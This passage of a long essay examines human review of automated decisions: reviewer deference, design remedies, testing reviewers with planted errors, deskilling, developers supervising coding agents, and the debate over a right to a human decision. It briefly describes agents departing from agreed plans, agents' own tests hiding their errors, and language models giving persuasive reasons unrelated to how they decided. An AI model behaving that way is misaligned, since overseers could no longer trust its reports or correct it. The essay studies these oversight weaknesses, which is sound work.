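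The reviewers in the cases above had little control, as Elish describes, but contrary to her description, they generally didn't take the blame. In Michigan, the head of the unemployment agency lost her post and moved to "special projects", according to the Associated Press (2017). In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that two agency supervisors were not liable to the remaining plaintiffs. In Australia, the anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two senior officials but did not refer them for prosecution, because it didn't have enough admissible evidence. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits affair, though the same prime minister stayed in power after the next election. Cigna's patients sued the company, not the doctors who had signed the denials.

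A likely reason is that Elish's examples involve a sudden accident and an identifiable operator. MiDAS and Robodebt caused harm through hundreds of thousands of small decisions, and there was rarely a single reviewer who could plausibly be held responsible. Most of the harm was to the people being assessed. The agencies accused them first and treated their failure to answer as proof.

The reviewers were still useful to the organisations. Cigna could point to a doctor's signature on every denial, and the MiDAS contractors tried to use the examiners' involvement to get a lawsuit dismissed. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for reassuring talk of a "human in the loop" that hides what the human actually does. It cites the technology policy researcher Ben Green's argument that requiring human oversight lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability"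 for the harm. A reviewer can protect an organisation this way even if nobody blames her.

Minab could still become a clearer example of Elish's crumple zone. The officials said some personnel relied too much on Maven, which puts the fault close to the people using it. But they also said that the administration's order left too little time and that the defense secretary had cut staff. If the Pentagon disciplines the officers and its report barely covers those decisions, the officers will have taken the blame for choices made above them.

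## Keeping reviewers able to catch errors

Reviewers may still defer to the software even when their organisation gives them time, information and real power to object. Designers have tried to prevent this by changing when the advice appears and what comes with it, or by adding another reviewer. Most of these remedies work only under some conditions, and nearly all take extra time.

### Judging before seeing the advice

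A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the software's has nothing to anchor on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They called all three cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for devices, such as checklists, that make people stop and think when they make a decision.

The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In the first forcing design, people answered alone and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

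| | No AI | Immediate suggestion with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but it made almost no difference overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate suggestions and 67 percent with forcing. So forcing helped people catch more errors but also made them less likely to benefit from good advice. It is worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than a needless override. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting half a minute.

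The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. An employer who asked staff which design they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and those who saw it after. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of customer reviews, found that the summaries swayed people most when they read them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion at all. Forming an opinion first seems to make people less open to advice in general, including good advice.

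It also takes time. The recruiter with 45 seconds per application would have to guess before she saw the score, and a guess would do little to keep a red number from swaying her.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation helps a reviewer mainly when it makes the software's answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced overreliance only in that case.

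Suppose software refuses a housing benefit because the applicant has too much in savings. An explanation that reads "savings: high importance" shows the reviewer what mattered, but she still has to search the bank statements to check the figure. If the explanation cites a line on page 4 of those statements, she may see within 20 seconds that the account belongs to the applicant's daughter.

If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer has to check 50 on average to find one error. That takes more than four hours at five minutes per check, but about 17 minutes at 20 seconds per check. Many people who would skip a five-minute check would do a 20-second one. But the pointer only helps with errors visible on page 4. If the software overlooked a letter on page 9 showing that the savings are gone, a reviewer who reads only page 4 will miss the error.

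An explanation can do harm if the recommendation is still hard to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, without improving the team's performance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Employers can also make checking more worthwhile, according to the same research. A manager could, for instance, reward reviewers for errors caught instead of cases closed.

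### Displayed uncertainty

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence, so that they know where to spend their effort, did not always help them catch errors. In the meal experiment, one comparison design displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and participants did no better with it than with an explanation alone. The clinicians who read knee scans also followed wrong diagnoses when the AI's stated confidence was low.

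How a model words its doubt may matter more than numbers. According to *Is That Clear?*, people rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". This is useful only if the model expresses doubt mostly about its wrong answers. Reviewers can't tell which answers to check if the model hedges all of them, and if it hedges only some, they may be less careful with the mistakes it states confidently.

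### Finding out who was right

People can't learn when to trust a system if they never find out which of its answers were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most laboratory studies put people in this position. Their analysis, first released in December 2025, re-examines the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers.

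The table uses that meta-analysis's measure, *g*, which is negative when people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Studies | Results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

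Explanations without feedback were clearly associated with worse results. Explanations with feedback may have been associated with better results, but the interval for that estimate includes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference when there were no explanations. This pattern makes sense if people use feedback to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers.

The evidence is correlational, though. Ten of the 74 studies gave participants feedback, and none randomly varied who got it, so those ten may have used tasks that suited people better.

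If Berger and colleagues are right, laboratory studies understate what reviewers could achieve after months on the job. But reviewers need feedback to improve, and a recruiter gets none on the people she rejects. Her employer could have someone thoroughly investigate a random sample of her decisions and tell her the results. This takes hours, but it is probably the only way she will learn which of her instincts are wrong.

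Feedback also affects motivation. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers added a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with colleagues. Both helped, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered. Changing the interface couldn't fix that, because the course used their comments to update the assistant only once.

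### A second reader

A second reviewer catches more errors but also adds mistaken objections. Suppose that 60 of the retailer's 600 rejections are wrong, and that each reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong rejections, objects to 10 percent of the correct ones, and makes mistakes independently of the other.

| Who can override | Wrong rejections caught (of 60) | Correct rejections overridden (of 540) |
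|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 36 | 54 |
| Either of two reviewers | 50 | 103 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 22 | 5 |

Neither rule for combining two reviewers' decisions is clearly better than having one reviewer. A second reviewer helps mainly because the two disagree on about 126 cases, which a third person can investigate by phoning the applicants. This more than doubles the work of review, and the gain would be smaller in practice because real reviewers miss some of the same errors. The MASAI trial reduced the work by giving only high-risk mammograms a second reader.

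The second reader could also be another AI system. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a language model as a grader of responses to questions from surgical patients, and the model's grades came close to those of physicians. An AI reader can check far more material than a person, but it may favour output that resembles its own, and it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

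Matching physicians' grades also doesn't show that a critic helps reviewers catch more errors. If the critic flags 70 percent of the errors, a reviewer who opens only flagged cases can catch at most 70 percent.

### When people stop practising

All of these remedies assume that the reviewer can still do the task. In her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to monitor it and step in when it fails. Stepping in requires more skill than the routine work did, but people no longer get the practice that maintained their skill. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely take over.

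The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648). This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

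This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

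Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. If lost skill were the only problem, the AI would probably have made up for more of it. Different patients or hurried doctors could explain both falls, but doctors who had come to rely on the AI might also have become less attentive whether or not they were using it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of patients before they had the AI, 31.5 percent with it and 30.0 percent after it was gone, so there was no sign of lasting skill loss. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but did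 not clearly keep that gain.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. A three-year study by Okumura and others found that detection without AI held up. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but the doctors may also have improved over the three years for unrelated reasons.

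So it remains unclear whether the AI eroded these doctors' skills. They all kept performing colonoscopies, whereas a lender that stops assessing loans by hand gives its staff no practice. If it promises applicants a human alternative five years later, it may have nobody left who can judge a loan from payslips. Staff would stay in practice if they regularly decided a share of applications without the score.

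### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Many organisations judge their reviewers by how often they override the software, but that rate doesn't distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5 percent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so about two thirds of the overrides were mistakes.

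*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the rate at which people accept an AI's answers doesn't separate those who relied on the AI from those who had reached the same answer themselves.

An organisation can learn more from planted errors, such as the invented applicants hidden among the retailer's 600. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 50 to 69 percent. If she catches 12 of 20, the rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 39 to 78 percent, which is too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one.

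The catch rate needs a companion figure, because someone who overrides everything catches every error. The test should therefore include decisions known to be correct. If *H* is the share of errors she catches and *F* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides, signal detection theory measures her ability to tell them apart as

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and overrides 10 percent of correct decisions has a *d*′ of 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. Suppose her manager complains about missed errors, and she then catches 80 percent but overrides 24 percent of correct decisions. Her *d*′ is now 0.84 + 0.71 = 1.55. She has become more suspicious, but hardly any better at recognising errors. Something similar happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where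 different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

Testers can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, and the mix they plant may not match the mix in real work. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people caught 82 percent of wrong digits but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of about 57 percent. If nine tenths of real errors were accounting errors, the true rate would be about 36 percent.

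As in laboratory studies, the extra errors may also keep reviewers unusually alert, especially if they suspect they are being tested. Reviewers can't phone an invented applicant, so the test doesn't measure how well they catch errors by calling people. If the tester alters a real person's file instead, someone has to correct it before the decision goes out.

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians practise on simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations.

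### Oversight beyond the single case

A reviewer who keeps catching the same error needs someone who can fix its cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that separates the task layer, where people and software do the work, from the oversight layer, where people watch that work and can step in. Overseers monitor the work, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if needed, and then monitor the effect.

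The framework further divides oversight by what the overseer can change. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects one patient's report. In systemic oversight, a developer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal or contractual duties. Michigan's unemployment agency needed systemic oversight, because an examiner could notice an implausible weekly wage in one file, but only someone higher up could stop the program from averaging wages.

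Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: a human takes over when the system fails (handover), a human catches the system's mistakes (error detection), or the two achieve synergy. Each goal needs a different test. Planted errors can measure error detection, but they are a poor test of whether staff could run the service for a week without the software.

The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These exercises tested whether the template was practical, but it is still unknown whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

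### Supervising software agents

Software agents plan a task, use tools and act by themselves, so a person who approved every step would lose much of the benefit. Faas and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, without whom the process produces nothing, from the alternative, a human on the loop, who can stop or correct a process that otherwise runs by itself.

Programmers moved from doing the work to overseeing it earlier than most. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites studies in which developers focused more on monitoring and debugging as agents took over the coding. But the 17 developers interviewed for the paper rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, such as a list of things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and then reviewed the result.

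The review was often incomplete. Developers found it hard to read code they hadn't written, and each correction could mean reading everything again. Some relied on the agreed plan to tell what the agent had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed, and trusted the agent most in areas they knew least. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests it wrote may contain the same misunderstanding as its code.

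Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks leave more to review, so the shortcuts probably become more tempting.

A developer can at least run the code, but a caseworker who supervises an agent that handles benefit claims has no such test. Suppose the agent takes 12 steps on each claim, from reading the payslips to writing the letter, and has an independent 98 percent chance of getting each step right. About 22 percent of claims would then contain an error, and a caseworker who approves only the letter may miss it. Approving every step of 200 claims in an eight-hour day would mean 2,400 approvals, with 12 seconds for each.

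Britain's ICO asked for evidence on agents between 8 October and 20 November 2026, and will use the responses in its guidance and its statutory code. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator expects organisations to assess human involvement across the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of automated decisions is not necessarily meaningful. It also wants organisations to keep logs that let them reconstruct what happened, and to involve people at "critical moments". For the benefit claims, one such moment is probably when the agent determines the claimant's income, since most later steps depend on that figure. A caseworker who compared the income figure with the payslips could catch an averaging error that the finished letter would not show.

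## Whether people should have a right to a human decision

Many people who defend a right to a human decision think human review matters for other reasons besides catching errors. If catching errors were its only purpose, lawmakers could drop it as soon as something else caught more of them.

*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso, Texas, with his young daughter just before Christmas 2022. He applied for food stamps, emergency cash and Medicaid for his daughter, and the state turned them down even though they qualified. Whenever he called to ask why, he got stuck in the same loop and never reached anyone who could explain. Legal aid lawyers later found that the state's automated eligibility system had wrongly refused thousands of people.

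Someone on the phone could have listened to him, made an exception for a child sleeping in a car, taken responsibility for the refusal, or noticed that the same fault was affecting everyone else. These are four separate arguments for involving a human, and they don't all support the same right.

### Being heard

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and perhaps never will be. They also object that automated decisions rely too much on what can be quantified. For example, a form would record Austin's income but probably not how living in a car was affecting his daughter.

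Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, borrows Plato's comparison of two doctors. One treats slaves, prescribing from experience and hurrying on without listening or explaining. The other, who treats free citizens, asks about the illness, explains it, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Even if both chose the same medicine, only the citizens' doctor would treat the patient as someone who can reason.

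The legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that officials generally show people this kind of respect. In a busy welfare office, an official may judge a claimant in minutes, dislike them, and discuss their failings to their face. Huq thinks an impersonal machine might spare people that, and notes that users of a therapy chatbot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This is fair about many offices, but software can humiliate people too. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reports that Colorado's benefits software made caseworkers record whether a claimant was a "beggar", although no federal or state policy required the question.

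Huq also objects that the law often settles in advance which facts count. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, a sympathetic listener can't change the result. But being heard still has practical value, because a claimant can show that the income figure is wrong, as many people in Michigan and Australia could have done if anyone had listened.

### Discretion and mercy

A rule fixes the result in advance, as a speed limit does, while a standard such as "drive reasonably" requires someone to judge each case. Citron argues that software inherently applies rules, so agencies should not automate policies that call for discretion. Signs of such a policy are that it says an official "may" do something or that it lets people plead circumstances nobody could have listed beforehand. Citron prefers well-made automation where consistency matters more than discretion.

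That argument dates from 2008. A language model can now apply a word like "reasonable" to an unfamiliar story, so the case for human discretion depends more on who should have the authority to make exceptions than on what software can do.

Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, which makes it a poor basis for a right. But a person can have a right to ask for mercy from someone with the power to grant it without having a right to receive it, as prisoners do when they petition for a pardon. Tasioulas adds that mercy doesn't always mean departing from the rules, since sentencing guidelines can treat an offender's repentance as a reason for leniency.

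The two sides are closer than they seem. Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which would rule them out for much of what courts do. The two sides disagree mainly about predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, and about decisions on benefits with clear rules.

### Someone who answers for the reasons

Tasioulas's main argument is about software that would replace judges. People can plan their lives around the law only if officials actually apply it. He therefore thinks the law must be the reason for a decision, and that it isn't enough for the decision to match the law.

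Tasioulas contrasts this with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas objects that a persuasive opinion could be a rationalisation unrelated to how the AI reached its result. He cites an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. If another program had written a paragraph about the shape of the animal's ears, the paragraph would have sounded convincing without explaining the classification. Language models have made this worry more pressing, because they can write good reasons for almost any outcome.

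Even a system that gave its real reasons would lack what Tasioulas calls answerability. A judge commits to a decision and can be held responsible for it, and the losing party may value that even if they think the judge was wrong. The people who designed or bought the software are responsible for it in general, but none of them decided the individual case.

Part of this argument depends on his premise that AI can't weigh its own aims and commit to them. Newer systems write long deliberations about what they ought to do, and philosophers can disagree about whether that counts as weighing aims and committing to them. The practical point holds either way, because an affected person can complain about an official, and the official's employer can dismiss them.

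Critics answer that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges also rationalise their decisions. He replies that a human process at least makes genuine answerability possible, and that this has some value in itself. This reply is more convincing for an appeal court than for the Cigna doctors, who signed decisions they could not have given reasons for. It is also weaker for private companies, because a lender may choose its own criteria within limits, while a court owes it to everyone to apply the same public law.

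### One mistake in thousands of cases

Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Citron reports that one rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that had no basis in law. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. A careless caseworker could have made some of the same mistakes, but they would have affected only that caseworker's clients.

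A right to a human decision would not have been enough to prevent this, because caseworkers already reviewed and finalised the system's decisions. Some knew about particular faults and entered fictitious data to get around them. Citron therefore wants hearing officers to learn about automation bias and to explain in detail why they relied on the software. She also wants the system to record which facts and rules produced each decision.

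An affected person may still need an expert to find a faulty rule. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's costs. Citron objects that when courts apply this test one case at a time, they count the whole cost of the expert but only a tiny part of the benefit.

Suppose an expert charges $50,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a rule that wrongly costs 1,000 families $600 each. For one family, the expected benefit is $120, so the inquiry looks absurd. For all of them it is $120,000. In general, the inquiry is worthwhile if

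*pnb* > *K*,

where *p* is the chance of finding the fault, *n* the number of people it affects, *b* the average loss and *K* the cost.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that individuals should be able to challenge AI decisions, in addition to any regulation of the system as a whole. It models this right on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* likewise argues that one person's challenge can expose an error that affects many others and save money in the long run. But someone has to follow up on the challenges. Michigan received thousands of appeals and still took years to deal with the averaging behind many of them.

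A right to contest a decision is also different from a right to have a human make it. As in Brazil, a company could answer a challenge by running the software again, which would not satisfy someone who objects to the model.

### A right to a better machine

Huq, who writes mainly about decisions by the state, would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Besides giving accurate confidence figures, the system must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet common industry standards of performance and respect due process, privacy and equality. People could enforce this right in court. Huq admits the details need more work.

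He first argues that where a machine can do the task at all, it often makes fewer errors than people do, and that human overrides can add errors. His main example is federal sentencing in the United States, where guidelines worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence against giving every judge full discretion in every case, but weaker evidence against letting a person who has lost ask for a second look.

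Appeals can also increase the number of errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines a grading system whose low marks are challenged mostly by wealthy parents. Suppose it wrongly gives 30 students low grades and rightly gives 300 others low grades. If three of the 30 appeal and all succeed, while 30 of the 300 appeal and six succeed, the number of wrong grades rises from 30 to 33. Better-off students also get most of the benefit. Appeals could instead reduce errors if more of the wrongly graded students complained, so their effect depends on who appeals and how good the reviewers are.

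Huq himself discusses the hardest case for his view, that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq thinks the important question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong. He points out that criminal courts also accept some wrongful convictions, because they require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. But someone wrongly convicted can appeal without showing that courts convict too many innocent people. Under Huq's right alone, Taylor might have no remedy if the system met its standards.

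It would also be hard for her to show that it didn't, because she would need figures on thousands of other applicants, which the agency would have. As a partial solution, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* suggests letting affected groups challenge AI systems collectively. A tenants' organisation could afford an expert more easily than one applicant could, but Taylor would still need somewhere to live while the case went on.

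### Inconsistent humans

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make a related case against human judgement in their book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements, and Tasioulas summarises the three kinds they distinguish. One loan officer may be stricter overall than another. Two equally strict officers may be strict with different people, one with students and the other with the self-employed. The same officer may also refuse more people on the Monday after their football team has lost.

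Their most striking example comes from the American asylum system. Among judges assigned applications at random, one admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. If both saw similar applicants, they would have disagreed about at least 83 in every 100. One of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 41.5 percent, whatever the right answers are. Most pairs of judges would differ much less than these two extremes, but applicants can't choose their judge.

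Sunstein argues that an algorithm avoids this problem because the same code gives the same answer in identical cases. That is less true of a language model, which may answer the same question differently on a second try, than of a points table. Tasioulas also objects that departing from a rule is not noise if there is a good reason to do so and officials reliably recognise it, though the study of 62 bail judges suggests that only a minority do.

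Consistency has a drawback when many organisations use the same system. Suppose that each of five loan officers at different banks wrongly refuses 20 percent of good applicants, independently of the others. All five would refuse only about three in 10,000 good applicants. If the banks instead shared software that wrongly refuses 5 percent, all five would refuse the same 500 in 10,000. The contrast would be smaller in practice because real loan officers share some prejudices. Still, inconsistency among lenders gives rejected applicants a reason to try another one, though asylum seekers usually have no other judge to try.

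### Who pays for review

Every review takes time, and part of the burden falls on people other than the one who asked for it. A lender can pass the cost on to borrowers, and a benefits office with a fixed number of staff makes other claimants wait. Huq cites Judge Henry Friendly's point that at some stage the cost of another safeguard substantially outweighs its benefit to the individual.

Human procedures can also burden the people they are meant to help. Howe (2025) describes Ms Holmes, a food stamp applicant in Missouri who used a prepaid phone because she had little money. She would have preferred a scheduled interview in person, but had to wait a few days for the agency to call her. A right to a human is much less useful if applicants can only speak to that person by phone, at a time the agency alone chooses.

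Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the advantage held by those who get human attention in practice. Well-off clients can pay for human lawyers while others make do with software, and some online platforms moderate most posts in bulk but have people review those of a select few. A legal right to a human decision could spread this privilege more evenly. It could also make it less even if people have to know about the right, fill in forms and wait, since those with money and education will find this easier. An agency could reduce the problem by contacting people it has refused instead of waiting for them to appeal.

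### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green has a different objection, which applies even if review costs nothing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do well. He also argued that promising that a human will have the final say makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and avoid blame for it.

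Green proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and that evidence supports any human oversight the agency plans to rely on. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. If Colorado had needed evidence that caseworkers could catch faulty rules, it might have tested the caseworkers on a few faulty rules before the system went live.

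In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai also want agencies to ask beforehand whether a tool is likely to do better than the existing process. But they address their advice to administrators, and Green wouldn't let administrators make the decision. His version is harder to evade but probably much slower, which matters if the existing process is bad. Requiring public approval also may not protect unpopular groups, because voters may like a harsh crackdown on benefit fraud.

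Approving a system in advance can't help someone the system later wrongly refuses, so advance approval complements a right to review more than it replaces one. CDT's *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a brief on public benefits, recommends both that humans take part in individual decisions and that people who receive benefits have a real say in how agencies use AI.

### What people prefer and what treats them justly

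In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments on how fair people think human and AI judges are. Participants generally thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and its decisions were easier to understand, and the researchers suggest such changes might even eliminate it. Much of the human judge's advantage seemed to come from participants' belief that a human would be more accurate and thorough.

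So people prefer human decisions partly because they expect them to be better, and they might give up that preference if they turned out to be wrong. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that public demand for human decisions may in time give way to demand for AI ones. Another part of the preference may not depend on accuracy. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose the algorithm herself but found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even knowing that a human might make more errors.

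Surveys often measure something broader than support for a right to a human decision. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 55 percent of American adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Someone could want that control in order to choose an automated decision over a human one.

A preference for human decisions can also lead to worse treatment. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, was using a highly effective machine-learning tool to find dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and those people found defective pipes far less often, according to Huq. Residents may have had good reason to distrust their city after years of contaminated water, but having a person decide did not help the families whose pipes were missed.

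A company could make rejected applicants feel fairly treated by giving them a friendly person to talk to who has no power to change the decision. Perceived fairness therefore can't settle whether a right to a human decision is justified. Public bodies still have reason to care whether people feel fairly treated, because those who think a process is unfair may be less willing to accept the result.

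### Whether people can waive the right

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award before it becomes final. Suppose two building firms wanted to skip the human review to save money.

If the right to a human decision exists to protect accuracy, it is hard to see why two informed companies shouldn't be allowed to waive it. Forbidding waivers also seems inconsistent with a right based on respect for people's capacity to reason and choose. But the public has an interest too, because other people benefit when someone challenges a faulty rule, and they lose that benefit if everyone waives the right to do so.

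Consent also means less when the other side writes the contract. A tenant who has to accept AI arbitration to get a flat has not chosen it the way the building firms have. The GDPR takes a middle position by letting people who consent to a solely automated decision ask for a human afterwards. Courts have mostly been more cautious than arbitrators. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, Stern (2024), an Australian appeal judge, finds a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judges' decisions, at least for now.

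### When the machine is more accurate

A person can consistently want software to make the first decision and a human to review a refusal. Suppose software wrongly refuses 2 percent of eligible claimants and a caseworker wrongly refuses 5 percent. An eligible claimant who cares only about getting the benefit should choose the software. If it refuses her, she should then ask for the caseworker, because any chance of a correction is better than none.

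The machine's greater accuracy is therefore a good argument against making a human decide every case, but a much weaker one against review on request. It still counts somewhat against review on request, because reviewers also reverse some correct refusals.

Someone might want a human to decide from the start, even knowing how likely the human and the software each are to be wrong. If the risk is mainly her own, as when a patient asks for a doctor to read her scan, there is little reason to refuse beyond the cost. A defendant's preference for a human bail judge should count for less if a worse prediction puts other people in danger. If the right rests only on accuracy, a patient whose hospital offers only a human reader would have an equally good claim to software that reads scans more accurately.

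A benefits office could try to satisfy both sides by having a named official hear the claimant and sign the reasons for the decision, while letting the software's decision stand unless the claimant brings a fact the software didn't have. That would protect most of the software's accuracy and give the claimant someone to talk to. But Tasioulas could object that an official who isn't allowed to disagree with a decision can't really answer for it.
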